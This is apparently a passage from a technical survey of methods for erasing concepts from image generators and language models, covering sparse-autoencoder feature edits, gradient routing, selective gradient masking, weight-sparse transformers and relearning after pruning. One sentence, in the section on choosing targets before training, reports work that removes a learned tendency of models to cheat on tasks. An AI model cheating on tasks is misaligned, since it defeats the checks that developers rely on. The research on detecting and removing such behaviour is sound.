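If two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the second is present, at strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first direction changes them to (0, 0.8). An encoder that takes the dot product of the activations with each direction gets 0.6 for the first feature and 1 for the second. If it keeps only the larger value, the first feature counts as absent, so removing that feature leaves the activations unchanged.

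The same method works for three features 120 degrees apart, where no linear edit could remove one and fully protect the others. If features 2 and 3 are present with equal strength, the encoder reads −1 for feature 1 and ½ for each of the others. Keeping only the two largest readings makes feature 1 inactive, so suppressing it leaves features 2 and 3 unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder can do this because TopK is non-linear. It first detects which features are present and then subtracts only the unwanted one, so its success depends on detecting them correctly.

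### Erasing objects and styles from an image generator

Cywiński and Deja choose features by comparing the target concept with other concepts:

score(i) = μᵢ(target) / Σⱼ μⱼ(target) − μᵢ(others) / Σⱼ μⱼ(others)

Here μᵢ is the average activation of feature i at a given denoising step. Dividing it by the total activation of all features gives the feature's share. A feature that is equally prominent in every picture scores about zero, so the method doesn't remove it, much as Forget-It-All keeps weights that are important for many targets. The method selected only 1.9 features per object on average. When a selected feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies its activation by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept instead of just removing the concept.

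The tests used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. The autoencoders learned from 81,600 prompts that covered the same objects and styles. The tests therefore provide little evidence about damage to anything outside the benchmark, such as an object that isn't among the 20.

Ordinary training can still let related concepts share features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) show this in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, using combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style". When they used SAeUron to remove cartoon dogs, the model's images of cartoon flowers also got worse.

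Their own method, SAEParate, trains the dictionary to keep labelled concepts apart. It summarises each picture as a list of feature activations, giving most weight to the positions that the prompt's words for the concept influence most, and scales the list to length 1. Call the result uᵢ. For every two pictures i and j of the same concept, training lowers

−log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/T) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/T) ]

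where the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch and T is a constant that controls how strongly similar pictures count. The value is low when two pictures of dogs have similar feature activations and pictures of other things have different ones. The method adds this term to the usual loss and gives the encoder an extra layer, so that it can tell similar concepts apart.

UnlearnCanvas has no results for ConceptPrune. The closest comparison there is SalUn, which selects the weights most relevant to the target and fine-tunes only those. *SAEmnesia*, another method in the comparison, assigns each labelled concept to one feature. *SAEmnesia* (2025) motivates this by pointing out that SAeUron's training can spread a concept over several features. For removing one object at a time, Kim and colleagues report these results:

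| Method | Target no longer recognised | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

SAeUron did worse than SalUn on all three measures, so using features isn't enough by itself. Its results also depend heavily on the settings. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Cywiński and Deja reported more forgetting (84.2 per cent), but only 76.8 per cent of styles were still recognisable. SAEParate produced more forgetting than SalUn but scored about five points lower on styles.

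The differences are much larger for combinations, where the generator should lose cartoon dogs but keep other cartoons and other dogs:

| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The two consistency scores test prompts that share only part of the combination. SAEParate seems to solve the problem that looked impossible earlier, where an English springer and an English setter needed many of the same features. A dictionary can store a shared feature twice, once for each breed, and suppress it only when the picture shows a springer. After the new training, the sets of features selected for different objects no longer overlapped.

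This is true of the dictionary, but the generator underneath still draws both breeds with the same neurons. The method also needs labels for the concepts, and Kim and colleagues test preservation mainly on concepts that it learned to separate. But they trained a version on only half of the styles and found that it improved the removal of the other half too.

### How separate are the features?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionary features with neurons, again meaning entries of a layer's output, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers first took the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech. About 38 per cent of these were common to all four. Among the features of a dictionary with about 16,000 entries, the figure was still 18 per cent.

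They then measured how well a neuron's activations distinguish k concepts. If fᵢ is the distribution of its activations on concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

This measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On the 14 subjects of DBpedia, the average was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the smaller dictionary and 0.680 for one with 65,000 features. On emotions, the average rose only from 0.322 to 0.446.

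These scores may make the dictionaries look better than they are. A feature that was active for only one concept scores 1, even if it was active very rarely. The scores also cover only the concepts that researchers have labelled, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes. For example, a feature might separate companies from schools perfectly and still respond to many unrelated kinds of company.

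In a more practical test, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase a concept and measured how much more accuracy and confidence fell on that concept than on others. When they set whole units to zero, dictionary features beat neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, no better than chance. The entries of a layer's output are also a weak baseline, because the output has no privileged basis.

Features gave much better results when the researchers suppressed them only partly. Their method estimates the probability π that an activation came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally common beforehand, and multiplies the activation by 1 − π. If an activation of 3 is three times as likely with the target as with the only alternative, π is 0.75, so the activation is multiplied by 0.25 and falls to 0.75. With this method, features gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons.

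Haider and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their ranges to dictionary features. In a dictionary with 65,000 entries, zeroing whole features lowered scores on the other subjects by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2, while zeroing only the target's range lowered scores by 9.8 points and raised perplexity by 0.3. Many features evidently serve several concepts, so engineers who delete whole features still cause some of the damage they hoped to avoid by leaving neurons alone.

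### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. This is called *feature splitting*, and it usually happens in larger dictionaries. For example, a dictionary might have separate features for golf balls on grass and golf balls in the air. If engineers find and remove only one of them, the generator can still draw golf balls in the other setting.

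*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for English springers. An accurate description of a springer would use both, but training favors descriptions with few active features, so the springer feature can absorb the information about dogs. The dog feature then doesn't activate for springers. Suppressing it would miss them, while suppressing the springer feature would also remove the information that the picture shows a dog.

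Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits both splitting and absorption. One possible remedy is to use *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The small dictionaries must reconstruct the activations by themselves, which encourages them to keep broad features intact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), this design produced the features that scored highest for having a single meaning. Kim and colleagues found that their training also works with Matryoshka autoencoders, and they expect better dictionaries to reduce both problems.

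### Moving the edit into the weights

SAeUron and SAEParate leave the generator's weights unchanged and run the autoencoder each time a picture is generated. Cywiński and Deja found that this slowed generation by 10 per cent. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator that needs only one to four steps, *Concept Acupuncturist* measured a slowdown of 73 per cent. A more serious problem is that anyone with a copy of the model can remove the autoencoder, just as they could remove a filter. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage, since engineers can reverse the edit and the original generator stays intact. Their view is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not for one that publishes the weights.

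Concept Acupuncturist uses the autoencoder only to produce training examples, so the finished model doesn't contain one. It searches four attention blocks of the denoiser for the feature that best distinguishes the target, then runs prompts for the target and records the inputs to that block. For each input, it suppresses the target's features and records the corrected output. It then fine-tunes the block to produce these corrected outputs for the target and the original outputs for other prompts. Fine-tuning took about 11 minutes because it trains the block without running the whole generator each time.

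The comparison includes ConceptPrune, which deletes weights, and SAeUron. Each cell gives the average share of pictures without the target, followed by FID, for four targets (nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes):

| Generator | ConceptPrune | SAeUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 45.0%, 37.4 | 22.9%, 27.8 | 69.1%, 30.5 |
| SDXL | 77.9%, 197.3 | 42.1%, 47.4 | 89.2%, 43.4 |
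| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.3%, 81.1 | 97.4%, 266.8 | 95.4%, 82.3 |

These FID values seem to measure distance from the unedited generator's pictures, because a method that changed almost nothing scored 0.69. They aren't comparable with the FID values in the original ConceptPrune tests.

The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are probably the fairest to ConceptPrune, whose selection rule relies on a generator with many steps. On that model, the feature-based method removed the targets almost twice as often as ConceptPrune, with about the same change in the pictures. SAeUron removed them slightly more often but changed the pictures so much that its good results on UnlearnCanvas clearly don't carry over to every setting. The Concept Acupuncturist team had to adapt the other methods, though, and might not have found their best settings.

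The team also measured the damage inside SDXL-Turbo. They recorded the 20 most active features before and after each edit, and scored the edit highly if these features changed for the target concept but stayed the same for other prompts. Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90 out of 1 and ConceptPrune 0.58, partly because ConceptPrune disturbed many features on unrelated prompts. The team acknowledges that the measurement may favour Concept Acupuncturist, because it uses the same kind of autoencoder that guided that method.

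Some features were still shared between concepts. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but sometimes the whole person disappeared too. No single feature removed churches, and parachutes were still recognisable in more than half of the four-step pictures. Removing either object alone gave an FID of about 50, but removing both from the same block raised it to 67, and the share of pictures without a church fell from 80 to 64 per cent. Removing features therefore doesn't prevent damage from adding up when several targets share a block.

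### Editing what each neuron writes

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that changes the weights without any fine-tuning. PISCES uses an autoencoder trained on a feed-forward layer's outputs to break each neuron's column of outgoing weights into features. This works because the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. If a neuron's column is 0.6 times a Harry Potter feature plus 0.8 times a London feature, pruning the neuron would delete both, but PISCES removes only the Harry Potter part.

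The researchers find the unwanted features by checking which words each feature makes more or less likely, then inspecting the candidates by hand. They edit only the neurons in which these features are strong, setting each unwanted feature to a negative value. A feed-forward layer usually has several times as many hidden neurons as outputs, so editing each neuron's column separately allows changes that no single linear edit of the output could make.

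They erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, and compared the results with those of other methods. MEMIT also edits weights directly but works fact by fact, and RMU fine-tunes the model's internal activations. The figures are percentages of the original model's performance:

| Model | Method | Questions on the target | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
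| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

In Gemma, PISCES did better than both. In Llama, its lead over RMU is well within the margin of error. Even in the best result in the table, the model lost about an eighth of its accuracy on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't compare PISCES with deleting the same neurons outright, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of its precision comes from using features.

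PISCES depends on the quality of the dictionary. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. The model also tended to lose more of its general knowledge when removing a concept required editing many features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this loss to reconstruction error, since replacing a column with its decoded version removes whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Engineers could probably avoid much of the loss by adding only the intended change to the original column, as SAeUron does with activations.

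*CRISP* (2025), another method for making feature edits permanent, removed hazardous knowledge from the same two families of language model and preserved general ability better than earlier methods. It has the same weakness, because it relies on existing autoencoders and may work less well where they have not separated a concept from related ones.

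## Does keeping concepts apart during training reduce the damage?

Pruning and feature editing both work on a finished network, after training has determined how concepts overlap. Engineers can also influence that overlap during training. In the first controlled test of this idea, researchers made language models unlearn biology. With two of three unlearning methods, the models in which biology was most separate lost about four times less of their other knowledge. However, separation makes training less efficient, and engineers have to decide before training begins what they might later want to remove.

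### Reserving neurons for one concept

A network learns from an example in two passes. In the forward pass, it computes a prediction. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the layers to calculate a *gradient* for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Normally, every example can change every weight.

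Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered the backward pass so that examples of a chosen concept mainly change chosen neurons. Let L be the error, v any quantity the network computes, such as an activation, and u the quantities it computes directly from v. They replace the usual gradient with

∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · (∂̃L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

The engineers choose the factors α separately for each example. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training, and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient. The forward pass doesn't change, so all neurons still contribute to every prediction.

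Cloud and colleagues tried to make a small model of children's stories forget trees and forests. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers. For words typical of stories about trees, they weakened or reversed the gradients that reached the original neurons in those layers, a method called gradient routing. They did this most strongly for "tree", less for "bird" and hardly at all for "the". After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on 64 stories without trees. Deleting the same number of added neurons from a model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the routing had made the added neurons important.

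### Masking weights instead of activations

In the discussion of the forum post *Gradient Routing*, a reply from the team acknowledged that routing and deletion had hurt the story model's performance a lot. It added that masking individual weights worked much better than masking activations. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into a method called *Selective Gradient Masking*. They reserve a few hidden neurons and attention heads in every layer and treat three groups of training text differently:

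| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | normal | gradients of all other weights set to zero | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other material | reserved part switched off | normal | other weights only |
| Unlabelled | normal | normal | all weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which is ordinary pruning with the targets chosen in advance.

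A feed-forward layer shows why it matters what the engineers mask. The layer computes y = W₂h + b₂, so the gradient of a single outgoing weight is

∂L/∂W₂[i,j] = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · hⱼ

Blocking the gradient at hidden neuron j stops a training example from changing the neuron's incoming weights, but the example still changes the outgoing weights because their gradients don't pass through the block. The block also keeps part of the error signal from reaching earlier layers, which distorts the training of weights that should be learning. Setting the gradients of chosen weights to zero avoids both problems.

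The setup in the second row of the table also better prepares the network for losing the reserved part, because the network regularly trains on other material with that part switched off.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Engineers with labels for biology could leave it out of the training data, but they would miss any biology that nobody labelled, such as a passage on bacteria in an article about surgery. Routing can catch some of this unlabelled text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*.

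They suggest that labelled examples create useful features in the reserved neurons. Because these neurons are also active on unlabelled text, their features would help to predict related passages there. That would lower the error on those passages, so training would be less likely to build the same features elsewhere.

One experiment routed only the word "California" to one entry in the list of numbers passed between a model's layers. After training, that entry was also closely linked to Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed. A rival design, which ran a separate set of neurons only on stories labelled as being about trees, forgot nothing unless every such story had a label. This fits the explanation, because neurons that are inactive on unlabelled stories can't absorb anything from them.

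Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and ran new stories through it without masking. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories produced larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, and English stories did the opposite. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone can't explain why they learned so little Spanish.

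To measure how much they did learn, Shilov and colleagues define *leakage* as

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well on Spanish) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two counts, called leakage, is 0.007. With up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 in a model with 64 million parameters. Leakage was higher in smaller models, so it may be lower still in larger ones, but even the largest model in this comparison was tiny. Spanish is also an easy test case, since many of its words never occur in English stories.

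### What the deletion costs

Cloud and colleagues also tested a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden neurons in each of eight layers. The table shows the model's average prediction error per token, on a scale where an increase of 0.69 doubles perplexity:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After further training |
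|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion alone wasn't selective. Perplexity rose about sevenfold on general text and about fivefold on biology. Biology came out worse after further training, first for 32 steps on general text and then in a short attempt to reteach biology from two documents. Perplexity was then 20 per cent above its original level on biology and 3 per cent above it on general text. So the reserved neurons held something specific to biology, but also much that the model needed for other text and could quickly relearn. The model had never been trained without them, which may explain why the initial damage was so large.

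Selective Gradient Masking did better on a harder task. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained some models without the biology articles and others without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

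They express the results in terms of computing power. From ordinary models of four sizes, they estimated how the error ℓ falls as training compute C rises, using a curve of the form ℓ = αC^(−β). This converts any error into the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model could do equally well with 38 per cent less compute:

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
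|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leave out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The penalties for leaving out articles are negative on general subjects because those models used the saved compute to train on the remaining articles. Masking removed the most biology and kept more medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter did, but it made the model modestly worse at everything else. The original form of gradient routing was far less efficient on this task. Its final errors were about the same as those the model trained without biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through training.

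Much of the 38 per cent probably comes from absorption. Medical articles contain unlabelled biology, and deleting the reserved neurons also removed whatever they had learned from it. Some of this loss is intended, since the aim was to remove biology wherever it occurred. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing may allow a better trade-off.

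The penalty for biology was 99 per cent after the deletion, but it was already 85 per cent before, so the model had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15 per cent of the compute. The model had therefore never learned most of the biology it seemed to forget. This doesn't matter to engineers who only want a model without biology, but it does if they also want to offer the full version to approved users. With 256 reserved neurons per layer and looser masking, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after.

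### Separating concepts that share features

Training can also give two related concepts separate copies of the features they would normally share, but this takes some effort.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on the second half alone. Its average error was below 0.09 on the digits 5 to 9 and about 0.32 on 0 to 4, which it reconstructed as nearly the same blur each time. Normally, an encoding learned from one group of digits also works for the other, presumably because all digits have similar strokes. Routing separated the groups only with a strong penalty on large values in the encoding, and the researchers call the separation "unnatural".

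They did the same with a classifier for 100 kinds of object, split into two groups of 50. The separation worked, but accuracy fell considerably, and brief checks suggested that the routing was responsible. A network that has to learn the same features twice has less room for everything else. Engineers could probably train an image generator to keep English springers apart from English setters in the same way, but it might draw both less well.

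### Six models with different degrees of separation

These experiments don't show whether separation itself reduces collateral damage, because the methods differ in many other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying only the model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

They trained six models on Wikipedia, using the same model size and reserved neurons as Shilov and colleagues. They applied Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each model's training steps and used ordinary training before that. They put the masking at the end because mixing it with ordinary training throughout would have let absorption separate biology strongly even in the models with little masking. They left the reserved neurons in place after training because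 they were using the masking only to make the models differ in *entanglement*, the sharing of structure between bodies of knowledge.

To check that training had kept the concepts apart, the researchers took 1,024 passages each from biology, related subjects and everything else. For each passage, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens and scaled the result to length 1, so that each group of passages formed a cloud of points. They then compared the clouds using three measures. The first compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between clouds, the second compares the clouds' averages after a non-linear transformation, and the third calculates how far one cloud would have to move to match another, averaged over many random directions.

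By all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masking rose. The biggest step came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models fell into two groups. Related subjects also moved away from general ones, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did, even though the training had treated both alike.

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology in three ways. *Weighted gradient ascent* raises the error on biology while lowering it on other text:

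L = CE(other text) − λ · CE_w(biology)

CE is the average prediction error, λ sets the balance, and the subscript w means that tokens the model predicts confidently count for more. *Weight divergence regularisation* doesn't use biology texts at all. It pushes the weights θ away from their original values θ₀ and relies on training with other text to preserve the rest:

L = CE(other text) − λ · √( average of (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

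The last method, RMU, steers the model's activations on biology text towards random directions and keeps its activations on other text near their original values.

For each method, the researchers tried four to six settings, with five runs of each, and kept the best trade-offs between forgetting and damage. They then compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4, which means about 50 per cent more perplexity:

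| Method | Damage to general subjects in the most separated models | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times lower, but error ranges overlap | lower, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear pattern |

Each baseline is the model without masking. With gradient ascent, the six models formed the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements. With RMU, one model did not fit this pattern, because 20 per cent masking worked about as well as 60 per cent or more. The result for weight divergence may be weaker because nothing in the method is aimed at biology.

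The choice of method mattered far more than the degree of separation. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to general subjects as weight divergence did, so a fourfold improvement in RMU is very small in absolute terms.

### What else could explain the difference

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training may have changed more than entanglement. It probably also changed where the knowledge is stored, because masking gathers biology into a few neurons, where gradient-based methods can easily change it without affecting much else. Earlier tests disagreed on whether it helps to know where knowledge is stored, and this experiment varies location and entanglement together.

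The models also started with different amounts of biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found that full masking left a model with much less of this knowledge even before deletion. The comparison measures changes from each model's starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may mean less lost knowledge in a model that already predicts biology badly. That could make the most separated models look better than they are. Repeating the comparison at equal amounts of lost knowledge, measured in compute, would help show whether it does.

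Each degree of masking also had only one trained model. The five runs repeated the unlearning but not the original training, so differences between individual models could be partly due to chance. The contrast between the two groups is more convincing than the order of the models within each group.

The measure of entanglement is a bigger limitation for pruning. Two subjects can form well-separated clusters in the final layer and still depend on the same neurons, just as two orthogonal features can. The researchers didn't count how many neurons biology shared with other subjects, in the final layer or any earlier one.

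The study also did not include pruning. All three of its unlearning methods are kinds of fine-tuning, which can repair some of the damage during training. Entanglement might therefore matter even more for pruning, but the existing results can't confirm this. Researchers could test it directly and fairly easily by deleting the neurons most active on biology from each of the six models and measuring the losses on other subjects.

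### Networks made mostly of zeros

Another approach separates concepts without anyone naming them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons. The layers can also be much wider for the same number of nonzero weights, and in the simple geometric estimate, the total damage from one deletion falls as the number of dimensions grows.

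The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while the rest of the model was held at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

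As with the grammar circuit in Llama, the tests didn't measure whether the model could still do other tasks. The circuit for quotation marks suggests that removing a circuit could harm them. Its main parts, two neurons and two channels of an attention head, have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses only nine. The others presumably serve some other purpose. The parts of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in the more complex circuits are still spread over several units that also do other jobs, though much less than in ordinary models.

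Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in weight-sparse models. They set a weight to zero, noted where the predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places. Then they restored the weight only where the description applied. A weight passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent, and the result held on new text. About 15 per cent of the remaining weights passed in one sparse model and 10 per cent in another, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

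Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models, although some had effects too small for it to judge reliably. Passing doesn't make a weight safe to prune, since a description could apply to up to half of all tokens.

The main drawback of sparse models is the compute they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to handle tables full of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. At a given total size, a model with sparser weights also makes worse predictions. The researchers have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

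Researchers have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between them. Changing one unit in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model more likely to choose a different quotation mark. The method could eventually help with existing networks, but so far it has only changed activations while the model is running and hasn't removed anything permanently.

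### Choosing the targets before training

Gradient routing and Selective Gradient Masking take much less compute, but engineers must name each target and label some examples of it before training starts. Because of absorption, they don't have to label every example. Naming targets in advance is realistic for dangerous biology, which developers can anticipate, but much less so for copyright, since a painter may object only after seeing what a finished generator can do. Keeping biology apart doesn't make it easier to remove that painter's style from the model, and retraining the model with a part reserved for the style would take about as much compute as retraining it without the painter's pictures.

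Engineers can add reserved neurons to an existing model, but this isolates only what the model learns afterward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks from models of up to 32 billion parameters.

If one in every 32 attention heads were reserved for each target subject, 32 subjects would use up every head in the Wikipedia model. A larger model would have more room, and related targets could share a reserved part if engineers were willing to remove them together. But Cloud and colleagues suspect that simple attempts to give many concepts their own neurons would make the whole network learn noticeably worse.

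## Does a pruned concept come back?

Engineers may train a pruned network further, either to recover quality lost in pruning or to teach it something new. In several experiments, further training restored much of what a network had lost, and neurons that had seemed mostly unrelated to a concept began to represent it. A list of concept-specific neurons may therefore be accurate only for the network as it was when the engineers examined it.

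### Compensation without training

Some compensation happens immediately, without any training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, and components later in the model compensated. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

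Researchers have described two ways a model can compensate for a removed attention head. First, the model rescales its activations to a standard overall size before the final step. If removing a head shrinks the total by 10 per cent, the rescaling enlarges every other contribution by about 11 per cent. Second, small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a signal cancel less when that signal is gone. *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation between attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause.

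Concept-specific neurons are harder to find when other parts of the network can compensate for their removal. Ablation measures what the network still loses after that compensation, so a neuron that contributes heavily to a concept can look dispensable. This is one reason to score the remaining neurons again after each round of pruning, as Pochinkov and Schoots did.

### Retraining after pruning

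Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the concept of location names from three small language models in an early study of relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They had first trained the models to label names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked all neurons by the difference between each neuron's average activation on location words and its average on other words, then pruned the top half, which removes much besides the location concept.

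The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found, and has a maximum of 1. Pruning lowered DistilBERT's score from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. That data still contained labelled location names, so the experiment shows how quickly a damaged model relearns a concept from examples, but does not show whether the concept would return without them.

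The ranking also probably did not always find the most important neurons. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

Lo and colleagues gave each neuron a *saliency* score to see where the concept had gone. The score is the neuron's place in the ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of salient neurons fell from 22 to 9 per cent, after adjusting for the number of neurons left in each layer. The share in an earlier layer rose from 14 to 20 per cent. Because saliency is a rank, some neurons always score near 1, however weakly the model represents the concept.

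A second score, *similarity*, compares what a neuron responded to before pruning and after retraining. It is the cosine between the average embeddings of the five words that activated the neuron most at each stage. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency for locations after retraining also tended to have high similarity, which suggests that the concept moved to neurons that already represented something similar. One neuron's top words before pruning included "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After retraining they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic", so the neuron had kept part of its old role and taken on more of the pruned concept.

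Lo and colleagues call this link tentative, and some of their figures don't fit it. When they pruned person names instead, the last two layers again had the highest average saliency after retraining, but average similarity in those layers was only 0.11 and 0.04. One neuron that had responded to "exist", "investment" and "dog" came to respond to "exist", "Hoover" and "Spencer". Relearning can apparently put a concept into a neuron that responds to unrelated words, which makes the neuron polysemantic. A second round of pruning would then probably damage other concepts more than the first did, though the researchers didn't try one.

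A concept can also return to the parts of the network that originally held it, if those parts still exist. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a language model that researchers corrupted and then retrained on the original data. The retrained model rebuilt its original mechanism, including an attention head that had lost its role.

### Concepts that can be read from the weights

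Nobody can list everything a neuron does in a language model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore used two-layer networks that learn logical formulas, such as

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₀ AND x₄)

Each bracket is a *clause* and counts as one concept. Their clauses had four to eight variables, but the principle is the same with two. The network should answer "true" if at least one clause is satisfied.

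The method for reading these networks comes from Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They found that training gives the variables of a clause positive weights on the same set of neurons. Each of these neurons computes roughly

ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b)

and so responds strongly only when both variables are true. In one network, the clause (x₃ AND x₁₁) used six neurons, one of which also served three other clauses. The network had 16 neurons for eight clauses, so the sharing didn't come from superposition.

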